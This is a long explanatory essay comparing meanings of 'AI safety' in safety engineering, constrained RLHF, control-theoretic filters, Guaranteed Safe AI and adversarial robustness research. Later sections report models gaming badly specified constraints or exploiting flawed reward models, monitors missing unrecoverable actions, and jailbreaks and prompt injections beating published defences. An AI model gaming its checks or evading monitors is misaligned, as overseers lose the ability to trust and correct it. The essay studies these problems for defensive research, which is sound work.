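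The reader turned to García and Fernández's survey, which the paper cites, and concluded that "safety" meant preventing injuries in places like factories and streets. Existential risk did not come up. The reader grants that such work makes worry about AI look more respectable, and that some of it may happen to help reduce existential risk. But it may also hide the work on existential risk, or make it look as though more is being done than really is. The post has no evidence on how often this happens, and its writer admits having no real answers.

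Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the word "safe". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), he argues that the goal is for the long-term future to go well, and that a safe AGI is only one part of that. His standard for "safe", which he takes from Yudkowsky, is surprisingly lax, requiring only that deploying the AGI carry no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

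Soares thinks that anyone who met this standard with a powerful AGI would have solved most of the alignment problem and could soon reduce the danger much further. He compares this to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. The majority answer from 10,000 runs will be right about 98% of the time. The comparison is loose because majority voting needs independent runs, and nobody can deploy a possibly lethal AGI 10,000 times.

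Usefulness matters more to his argument. A developer can make an AGI safe by keeping it too weak to do anything important, but this does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Soares wants a system that is safe and can also help to end the period of danger. He fears that the label encourages researchers to work instead on the far easier problem of building "a safe-but-useless AI" that they can argue counts as an AGI. Such a system would be like the robot that avoids collisions by never moving. This objection does not depend on whether people who work on robots or classifiers also use the word "safety".

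One person replying to Soares favoured "AGI safety", arguing that "AGI" implies a certain level of power. Greg Colbourn suggested "AGI x-safety", to exclude robot accidents and car crashes. Rob Bensinger was content with "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better term. Thomas Woodside, posting as ThomasW, defended plain "safety". He argued that people who hear it may think of self-driving cars, but they are at least thinking of AI systems that cause unintended harm, and he finds it easy to explain extinction as an extreme case. If they hear about "near-optimal outcomes" instead, he argued, they will take the phrase to mean whatever they already want.

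A new name can also lose its original meaning. Woodside thought "alignment" already had, because OpenAI had used it to describe InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF that he believed did nothing to reduce existential risk. Krueger reports in *Alignment and safety part one* that a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

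Alex Ray objects more to false claims than to names. He recalls whole rooms of research posters on small, bounded changes to a model's inputs. Nearly all the researchers claimed their work helped with safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and he says nearly all of them were wrong. He argues that training against the errors a team can see makes a model more capable but leaves the errors the team can't see. He still thinks such methods belong in a large toolkit. Whether he is right about their value depends on evidence from adversarial research, but banning the word "safety" would not have prevented the false claims, since many of the researchers could have claimed to help with alignment instead.

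### What safety engineers mean by "safety"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a guide for people who draft technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Each part of that phrase has its own definition:

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
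- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

The definition has changed little in decades. In the guide's first edition, ISO/IEC already defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, citing a document from 1986.

By this definition, safety is a property of a system in use, not of a model. Suppose a network that detects people misses one person in 1,000. In a fenced aisle where somebody steps into a robot's path ten times a year, it will miss someone about once a century. On an open floor with 1,000 such encounters a day, it will miss someone about once a day. If the robot there also has an independent laser scanner that fails once in 1,000 encounters, both will miss the same person about once in 1,000 days. A small, slow robot might then bruise the person's shin,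 while a forklift might kill them. The network is the same in every case, so the owner cannot judge from its accuracy alone whether the risk is tolerable.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX needed little further evidence because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Kroll and colleagues class robustness, alignment and benchmark scores as properties of components. They consider these necessary but not sufficient for safety, because an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

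Guide 51 also advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective, because people may take it as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". "Safe reinforcement learning" might then become "cost-limited reinforcement learning", which would at least prompt readers to ask what the cost measures.

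When someone mentioned AI safety on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin replied in *AI and safety* (2018) that the term might have nothing to do with safety as the engineers understood it. He quoted an AI safety agenda that ran from poisoned training data to superintelligence, and found no connection in it to injury or damage. He wondered whether its writers really meant reliability. Reliability is different from safety, because a robot that halts at every shadow is unreliable but may be quite safe, and a robot can reliably take a dangerous short cut through a crowd. Ladkin's complaint is fair for the passage he quoted, although it is easy to see how an uncontrollable superintelligence could injure people.

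A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies have applied the phrase to claims that a general-purpose model will not undermine its safeguards or cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying what level of risk they would accept. They warn that an official who approves military systems could mistake such a document for the traditional kind. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr did specify risk levels for nuclear power, proposing an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. Khlaaf and West want democratic institutions to set such limits for AI, with technologists supplying only the estimates.

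Supporters of separate names also argue that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while safety engineering includes the harm it may do in the attempt. Alignment is not enough for safety, since an obedient robot can misjudge its braking distance. But a system with harmful aims would also be a hazard, so the distinction doesn't put alignment outside safety.

### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains the change of meaning with a theory from psychology. Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that concepts related to harm tend to widen. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. People then applied the word to milder acts, such as unintended or one-off ones (vertical creep), and to new settings, such as offices and the internet (horizontal creep).

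Fearnley and Habli start from a baseline much like Guide 51's and find that the meaning of safety in AI has expanded in both directions. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk. Vertically, the threshold for damage to health has dropped from injury and trauma to effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, partly because chatbots can influence vulnerable users in ways that older machines could not.

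Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether widening the concept of safety is progress. A wider concept can make developers say which harms a safety case covers, and it draws attention to risks that a narrow technical check would miss, but it also causes disputes. After Britain's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept could become too broad to use, and ask researchers to state what they mean by it.

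The case for calling existential risk a new kind of harm is weaker than the case for calling injustice one, because killing everyone is plainly damage to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply in effect that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. They could also cite Guide 51, which describes being safe as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", since experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely.

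In the technical subfields, the word "safe" has lost its necessary connection to harm. A policy in a CMDP counts as safe if it keeps to the cost limit, whether the cost measures crushed feet or wasted electricity. Neither axis describes this change, because the word has not spread to milder or newer harms.

### Accidents outside the model

Safety engineers also object to where AI researchers look for the causes of accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024, first presented at a workshop in 2020), Raji and Dobbe compare three of the problems listed by Amodei and colleagues with real failures.

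For safe exploration, they examine companies that gather data by testing cars on public roads, which is a looser use of the term than is usual in reinforcement learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. This resembles the absent supervisor in the gridworlds, except that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards. The managers "rarely did so", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

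In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but had come to rely on it too much and did not realise that an override was needed. The car's monitoring of the steering wheel did not keep the driver engaged.

Raji and Dobbe use IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment as their example for scalable oversight. Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law kept it from using patient records. When a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations.

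Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research focuses too much on what the developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions, and too little on engineering practice and the people affected. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this criticism to the International AI Safety Report.

Better vision software might have prevented both crashes, so technical research is still relevant. But no test of that software would have revealed that Uber's managers were not checking on its drivers. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases to match the 2016 problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisations are to blame.

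Not all of these critics want to break up the field. Raji and Dobbe ask for a wider view of accidents. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and wants it to cover social bias as well as physical accidents. These critics object to calling a model safe just because it has passed a technical test.

### Replies to both groups

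People usually cope with a word that has several meanings. According to Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the definition of "safety" may change gradually in compounds such as "machinery safety" and completely in others such as "safety belt". Lamport took "safety" from Petri nets and gave it a different meaning, with no obvious harm to either field. Even Krueger, who dislikes some uses of "AI safety", thinks the confusion has not poisoned the discussion very much.

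This is a good defence of technical terms among specialists. A control theorist knows what a safe set is and will not mistake it for a claim about human extinction. The defence is less convincing for people who have to judge a subfield's work from outside it, such as Khlaaf and West's military official or a funder reading a list of project titles.

Separate names can also cut researchers off from useful work, as the duplicated research on detecting unfamiliar inputs showed. If researchers who study extinction risk from AI stopped reading papers on robustness, they might miss an attack that also works on the systems they worry about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would keep such work together whenever it aims to reduce harm from AI.

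Researchers could avoid much of the confusion without splitting the field. They could describe a result as "collision-free navigation under bounded braking error" and still present it at an AI safety workshop. This would follow Guide 51's advice and address part of the worry about dilution, though it would not satisfy Soares, who thinks "safety" is the wrong goal.

### The points in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as which risks are tolerable and who should decide. The rest is about facts, and the two cases lead to different expectations about them.

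| Question | Expectation behind one field | Expectation behind separate names |
|---|---|---|
| Do methods for constraining and controlling machines work on language models? | Yes, once researchers adapt them | Little carries over except the vocabulary |
| Does research on attacks and distributional shift reduce catastrophic risk? | Yes, because advanced systems will fail in related ways | Rarely; it mostly makes models more capable |
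| What do papers labelled "AI safety" study? | Overlapping problems, with shared methods and citations | Separate problems, studied by groups that seldom cite each other |
| What does the label do to funding? | It brings people and money to neglected problems | It lets one kind of work take credit or money meant for another |
| Do people mistake one kind of safety for another? | Seldom, because the context makes the meaning clear | Often enough to distort approvals and claims of progress |

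The answers may differ between subfields, so safety filters could belong with catastrophic-risk research even if image classifiers did not. For the first two questions, somebody has to show that a method or finding from one subfield helps with a problem in the other, not just that the problems are similar.

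## Whether constraint and control methods carry over to language models

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, a researcher on catastrophic risk, wrote a post about safe exploration and corrigibility. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied that machine learning researchers usually use "safe exploration" to mean that an agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident. Hubinger was instead asking how a trained policy explores and whether this helps people correct its goal. Shah thought the two problems were almost unrelated and said they should not share a name.

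The confusion affected the argument itself. Many algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. Hubinger called this quite easy to make safe on average, if the policy is otherwise safe and so is the environment. Shah pointed out that such exploration isn't safe in the usual sense, because a random action can send the agent into a trap.

Shah then separated two kinds of exploration. In across-episode exploration, the training algorithm makes the agent try different things in different runs to find the reward, as when a warehouse robot takes random turns early in training. In within-episode exploration, the policy itself gathers information during a single run, as when a trained robot drives around an unfamiliar building looking for the packing station.

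Hubinger worried that an agent explores only as far as exploring helps with the goal it already has. In a new building, the robot that learned to head for the north door would search until it found one, but it would have no reason to also visit the packing station to find out which place its owner meant. Exploration makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal, and a limit on collisions would not change that.

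Hubinger accepted the distinction. In a follow-up post he proposed defining safe exploration as better across-episode exploration, which covers work like Safety Gym. He also objected to the word "accident", because it can mean almost any failure the engineer didn't intend, or only the agent's failure to achieve its own goal, and preventing the second kind only makes the agent more capable. Shah answered that he had been reporting how the field uses the term, and agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for very powerful systems, because it assumes an engineer outside the whole system. Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, expected episodes to disappear as agents learn continuously, and the two kinds of exploration to merge.

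The exchange didn't settle the name, but it established that a count of unsafe steps in training is no evidence about which goal an agent has learned. Researchers have since tested a separate question, whether the methods behind such counts can be useful for language models.

### A cost limit for a chatbot

Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two responses they prefer. If the prompt is "How to become a serial killer", a person has to weigh a thorough answer against a harmless one in a single choice. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses once on each criterion. The helpfulness ranking trained a reward model R. The harmlessness ranking and the safety labels trained a cost model C, which should score harmful responses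 above zero and harmless ones below zero.

The team's aim was to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

This would rule out every response that the cost model scores as harmful, much like a safety property in formal methods. But it is hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average, as in a CMDP:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

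where d is a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser. They solved this with a Lagrange multiplier.

The change weakens the constraint more than it would in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative, so an average of zero would mean no unsafe steps. A language model's harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 99 responses cost −2 each and one costs 100, the average is still negative, at −0.98.

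Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model that they chose partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The constraint does not account for all of this improvement, because each round added new human labels and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed penalties is better evidence of its effect. Penalty weights that were too high or too low sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

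So the algorithm carried over to language models and had a measured effect on a real problem. A simulator can count a robot's collisions, but harm in text can't be counted that way, so the crowdworkers and the people who wrote their guidelines had to define it. The cost model learned an approximation of their definition. A version trained on data from all three rounds matched the safety labels about 86% of the time.

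Most of the "decision process" also disappeared, because each response counts as a single action in a single-turn conversation. The cost model scores only the text, not what the user does with it. A model that had learned the wrong goal but wrote harmless answers would therefore meet the cost limit.

### Better costs and stricter limits

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text, keeping the CMDP form, and *SafeDojo* (2026) extends it to robot policies trained inside a learned simulator. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the original definition of harm, since it measures harmfulness with a cost model that the Safe RLHF team released.

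An inaccurate cost model is a concern for constraint methods. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the cost model reacted to keywords. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response said to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

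They trace part of the problem to the rankings. Five responses to a prompt yield five safety labels but ten pairs to compare. Even when all five are harmless, each comparison pushes one response's cost up relative to another's, and this pressure can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on safe and unsafe labels alone. Their rule counts any information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user intends. This rule is clearer than a ranking, but its definition of harm is open to dispute, since a chemistry teacher and a poisoner may need the same facts.

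Their method also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess as small as the developer likes. In practice they use a moderate penalty without calculating the size the theorem requires. The theorem also covers only the average cost, so "certifiable" does not mean that individual responses are certified.

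Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final exam. Their algorithm sets aside some prompts during training, then uses them to calculate an upper bound on the model's average cost. Suppose the average over 400 such prompts is −0.3, with a standard deviation of 4. The bound at 95% confidence is

−0.3 + 1.65 × 4/√400 = 0.03

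which is above zero, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model. The same figures from 1,600 prompts would give −0.14, and the model would pass. Here a guarantee does carry over, though it is a statistical one. It covers the learned cost model's average on prompts like those in the test, which leaves out both errors in the cost model and users who write unusual prompts in order to cause harm.

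The two policies with equal average costs showed that rare, severe harms need a different limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost. In effect, it sorts the responses of the new model and the model it started from, each from least to most costly, and compares them rank by rank. The training rewards lower costs at each rank, and a developer can give more weight to the worst ranks. However, the constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any ranks that got worse, so it guarantees the full reduction in risk only if no rank got worse.

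The version that concentrated on the highest-cost responses gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Two other versions did worse than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%. The cost model used in training also judged these tests, which favours any method that is good at satisfying it. On a separate set of harmful prompts, judged by GPT-4o-mini, the best of these versions was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with the rest tied. This advantage is small given how much the results varied between training runs.

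Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, borrowed from control theory as well. Fine-tuning a model for a new task can undo its safety training, so they limit the share of safety examples on which the model may get noticeably worse. Let g be a cautious estimate of that share minus the permitted share. Each update to the weights must satisfy

dg/dt ≤ −κg

where κ is a positive setting. If h = −g, this is the barrier condition for the braking car. The safe set is now a set of network weights instead of a set of positions and speeds. If the ordinary update would break the condition, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies it.

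They tested this by fine-tuning models on data that was half harmful. Before fine-tuning, one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, gave harmful responses to 35% of test prompts. After fine-tuning to judge the sentiment of film reviews, it did so for 55% of prompts without protection and 34% with it. Because the method preserves the starting model's behaviour, good or bad, it left Llama-3.1-8B at 78%, close to its initial 79%. The method's guarantee that training never leaves the safe set requires exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches.

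### Why control theory and AI might need each other

All of these limits apply to a model's training or to its responses on average. Bajcsy and Fisac argue in *Human-AI Safety* that such limits miss how harm usually comes about, through a series of actions by the system and its user. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. "Take a bowl" is harmless text, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter should anticipate this and change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

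They think control engineering and AI research each have what the other lacks. Control engineers know how to analyse feedback between a machine and its surroundings, but they describe the surroundings by hand and tend to assume the worst about people, which makes their machines overcautious. AI researchers have models that can represent almost any situation and imitate human behaviour, but they lack a mature method for working out where a long interaction may lead. AI monitors also tend to detect danger without supplying a way out of it.

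Bajcsy and Fisac separate human values, which a system should pursue as well as it can, from human needs, which it must never violate. They define safety as continuing to meet those needs. This gives a chatbot something like a failure set, but they acknowledge that nobody can list every constraint by hand. They also want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour. Taken literally, this would leave almost nothing a chatbot could safely say, since people can ignore even good advice. They call for "appropriate pessimism" in models of people, but how much pessimism is appropriate remains an open problem.

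### A safety filter that reads text

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped to build such a filter, described in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the objection that refusal is not always safe. A language model that is steering a car towards an obstacle can't avoid the crash by declining to answer.

The ReGuard guardrail receives a text description of the situation. The designer supplies a margin of safety, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget. ReGuard learns a reachability value from this margin, and its monitor uses that value to determine when the fallback policy should take over.

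In one test task, an agent had to get a shopping cart's total under $50 by checkout, removing at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five $14 items and five $6 items, and the agent starts by removing the $6 items.

| Cheap items removed | Total | Removals left | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 5 | $30 |
| 1 | $94 | 4 | $38 |
| 2 | $88 | 3 | $46 |
| 3 | $82 | 2 | $54 |

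After the third removal the agent has two moves left, but it can no longer succeed. Like the car at 35 metres, it has left the safe set before anything has visibly gone wrong. A good filter would block the third removal.

ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, each succeeded with seven of eight carts. The driving test, in which a model steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles, was more informative. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, but ReGuard had the advantage of having trained in that simulator. A fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned on another language model's judgements of which actions were safe. That model reached the goal in 44.4% of runs.

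When the guardrails supervised other models, a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash raised the alarm too late for any fallback to help. ReGuard, which predicted further ahead, intervened earlier and improved the success rate of every model it supervised, including models larger than the one it was built on.

Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard advise a simulated human driver, played by a language model. ReGuard gave advice only when it classified the driver's intended action as dangerous, and the experimenters supplied it with the correct manoeuvre. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, so the filter's value depends heavily on who receives the advice.

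The mathematics and design of a safety filter thus carried over to text and brought a clear benefit, but the guarantee did not carry over. ReGuard failed in 18.8% of driving runs. Its monitor overestimated its fallback and flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. Training also requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, and the definition of harm is fixed in advance. Collisions and overspending are presumably good tests because they are easy to define.

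### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a more ambitious framework that aims to carry over the guarantee itself. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the braking car, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the rule against hitting the wall, and the verifier would prove that the car can always stop in time.

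One objection is that an accurate world model is harder to produce than the proof. Nobody has equations for how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice, or a formula for harm. A proof based on a poor world model is no more useful than the braking proof was on ice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that systems can game badly specified constraints, and that safer planning may need better world models or simulators. Gaming is a greater danger with more capable systems, because they can search more widely for plans that obey a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

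Defenders can reply that a specification need not contain all human values. For a system that runs a power grid, it could set limits on voltage and line loads, which engineers already know how to write. A world model can include bounds on its own errors, as the wet-road model did. And if the assumptions are explicit, outsiders can at least inspect and dispute them, which they can't do with a network's weights.

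These are good reasons to try the approach on power grids. They are less persuasive for a general-purpose assistant, whose tasks nobody can list in advance, and catastrophic-risk researchers worry mostly about general-purpose systems. A developer could restrict the assistant to well-specified tasks, but would then face Soares's complaint about systems that are safe because they do very little.

Since 2024 researchers have built modest versions of some of the parts. *MENTOR* (2026) puts a shield around language models that use tools, such as a program for booking travel. Deterministic code blocks the calls that a written specification forbids. If the rules forbid booking a flight but allow booking a train, the shield lets the model write "book_" and then blocks the tokens that could only lead to "book_flight". The code applies the rules reliably, but another language model first has to turn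 some of the tools' inputs and results into facts that the code can check. If that model misreads a result, the code will apply the rules to incorrect facts.

*SafeMCP* (2026) adds a world model that predicts the state a tool call will lead to and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. It then removes any tool that could cause irreversible harm from that state, so the agent can keep working with the rest. This is close to the reasoning behind a safe set, and people worried about loss of control also want to limit an agent's power in advance. But the world model is learned, so its predictions can be wrong in situations unlike its training data.

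The specification has proved harder to automate. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) try to learn it from examples of good and bad behaviour, such as a polite answer and an insulting one, or picking up a key and drinking poison in a game. In a small text-based navigation task, their agent committed fewer violations after the danger zones had moved. People still decide what counts as harm when they choose the examples, and they would have to invent examples of a catastrophe that has never happened.

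## Whether robustness and shift research bears on catastrophic risk

A network that has learned from examples what counts as harm will sometimes be wrong, and training another system to satisfy it can steer that system towards those mistakes. Some catastrophic-risk researchers care about adversarial robustness mainly for this reason. Others care because a language model has to keep refusing when people try to get its help with a weapon. Distributional shift matters because a system may leave training with the wrong goal, and nobody may notice until its surroundings change.

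### Helper models

FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, described the worry about mistaken networks in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful system use other machine learning systems, which FAR AI calls helpers, to train or check it. In RLHF the helper is the reward model, which can give high scores even to gibberish. Reinforcement learning will tend to find such errors, so the main system can exploit them without having any aims of its own.

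FAR AI subjectively rated several kinds of plan by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores answers during reinforcement learning | medium | high | high |
| Helps people judge work they could not judge alone | medium | high | high |
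| Supplies behaviour to imitate | medium | low | low to medium |
| Audits the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

Imitation does well because training rewards the main system only for matching the demonstrations. An auditor is safer than a scorer because its verdict doesn't feed straight back into training, though some of the danger returns if developers adjust the system until it passes the audit.

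FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never do. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Woodside and Hendrycks had used a similar argument about reward models to recruit robustness researchers. FAR AI instead preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when a helper system, such as a reward model, has flaws, because years of work on robustness had brought modest progress.

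A critic replied in the comments that RLHF is already such a method. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answer that the main system currently gives. When the main system finds a flaw in the reward model, people rate the strange answers that result, and the new ratings correct the reward model. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers have to collect more ratings, and larger models seem to need fewer. The critic assumed that people can recognise a bad answer.

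The number of additional ratings needed depends on how many other flaws each correction repairs. If a reward model has 1,000 flaws and correcting one also repairs 49 similar ones, 20 corrections are enough, but if each correction repairs only one flaw, developers need 1,000. The reply to the critic was that the second case may be closer to the truth, and that the problem will grow when developers train systems to do things no human can do. Such training takes longer and people rate its results more slowly, so a system could exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone corrected it. The critic thought this would mostly produce a worse product, which companies would have good reason to fix early.

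### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a way to test whether fixing one weakness in a system also protects it against others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An attacker trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version, although amateurs could beat the attackers. Letting KataGo search longer helped only partly. At ten million search steps per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, it still lost 72% of its games against an attacker.

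*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to the program's training. Tseng's team ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and also built a Go program on a different type of neural network. They trained or retrained attackers against each defence.

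| Defence | Search steps per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more such training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

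The rows come from different attackers, so they don't show how one attacker's win rate changes as the defender searches more. The attacker that won 81% of games, for example, won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps.

These results support FAR AI's position on how far repairs generalize. The program trained on known attack positions never lost to the original attacker, but after further training, that attacker won 92% of its games with only a slight change of strategy. Most of the attacks that worked reliably exploited versions of a single weakness that people can easily teach a novice to avoid. KataGo had trained on many examples of this weakness without learning to avoid it in general.

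The Go experiments also give the critic some support. Over the nine rounds, the defender learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained against, given enough search, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A reward model that receives fresh human ratings resembles the defender in the middle of those rounds, whereas the final tests used a program that was no longer being trained. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on a helper after the corrections stop, but much weaker evidence against RLHF while people are still rating answers.

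### Preventing misuse

The argument from misuse does not depend on assumptions about how future systems will learn. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, its developer will want it to refuse. This requires adversarial robustness, because the model must still refuse when the user chooses every word to defeat the refusal.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* accepts that misuse could be catastrophic but judges other precautions "considerably easier" than achieving very high robustness. For example, a developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data and offer a specialist model only to users who have verified their identity. It could also monitor for accounts that repeatedly ask suspicious questions. Monitoring works best if an attacker needs hundreds of answers. A single failure to refuse matters much more if a few good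 answers would be enough.

As Redwood Research acknowledges, precautions of this kind don't help with models whose weights anyone can download. Refusal training doesn't help much there either, because users can easily remove it.

### What image research gave language models

Researchers mostly study two kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answthat the developer trained the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page.

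Much of the mathematics from image research has no obvious use here. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that certificates and adversarial training both depend on a set S of small changes to a particular picture, whereas a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. The developer wants no harmful answer to any text, so S contains every possible prompt. "Harmful" also has no clear definition, unlike "misclassified", and researchers often use another language model to classify answers, which may be wrong or open to attack.

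Automatic attacks also carried over poorly from images to text. Against image classifiers, a simple program that follows the gradient finds stronger attacks than any person could. Text is made of separate words, which can't be adjusted smoothly like pixels. Skilled people still find better attacks on text than programs do, so thorough testing is slow and expensive. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, conclude that the field never solved the problem of small input changes and now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

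Testing each defence with an attack designed against it has proved more useful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models this way. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences against prompt injection had let through as little as 1% of a fixed list of known attacks, but more than 95% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt. The team also held a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario.

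Three of the 12 defences trained models on examples of attacks, much as Mądry's team had done with images, and none proved robust. Adversarial training has the same main weakness with language models as with images, which is that a new attacker can try attacks that nobody thought to include in the training.

Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, had warned that language-model research was neglecting lessons from image research, where adaptive attacks eventually beat more than 50 published defences. They doubted that outsiders would expose weak language-model defences in the same way, because attacking language models takes so much time and money. Eight months later Nasr's team did expose such weaknesses. But the team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Schwinn and colleagues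 may still be right that few independent researchers have the resources for such work. They propose following image research in studying simpler problems with measurable goals, so that different teams can compare results.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since made some models much harder to misuse, mainly by adding safeguards around them. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak against one leading model, but over 7 hours to invent a new one against another model released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against especially well.

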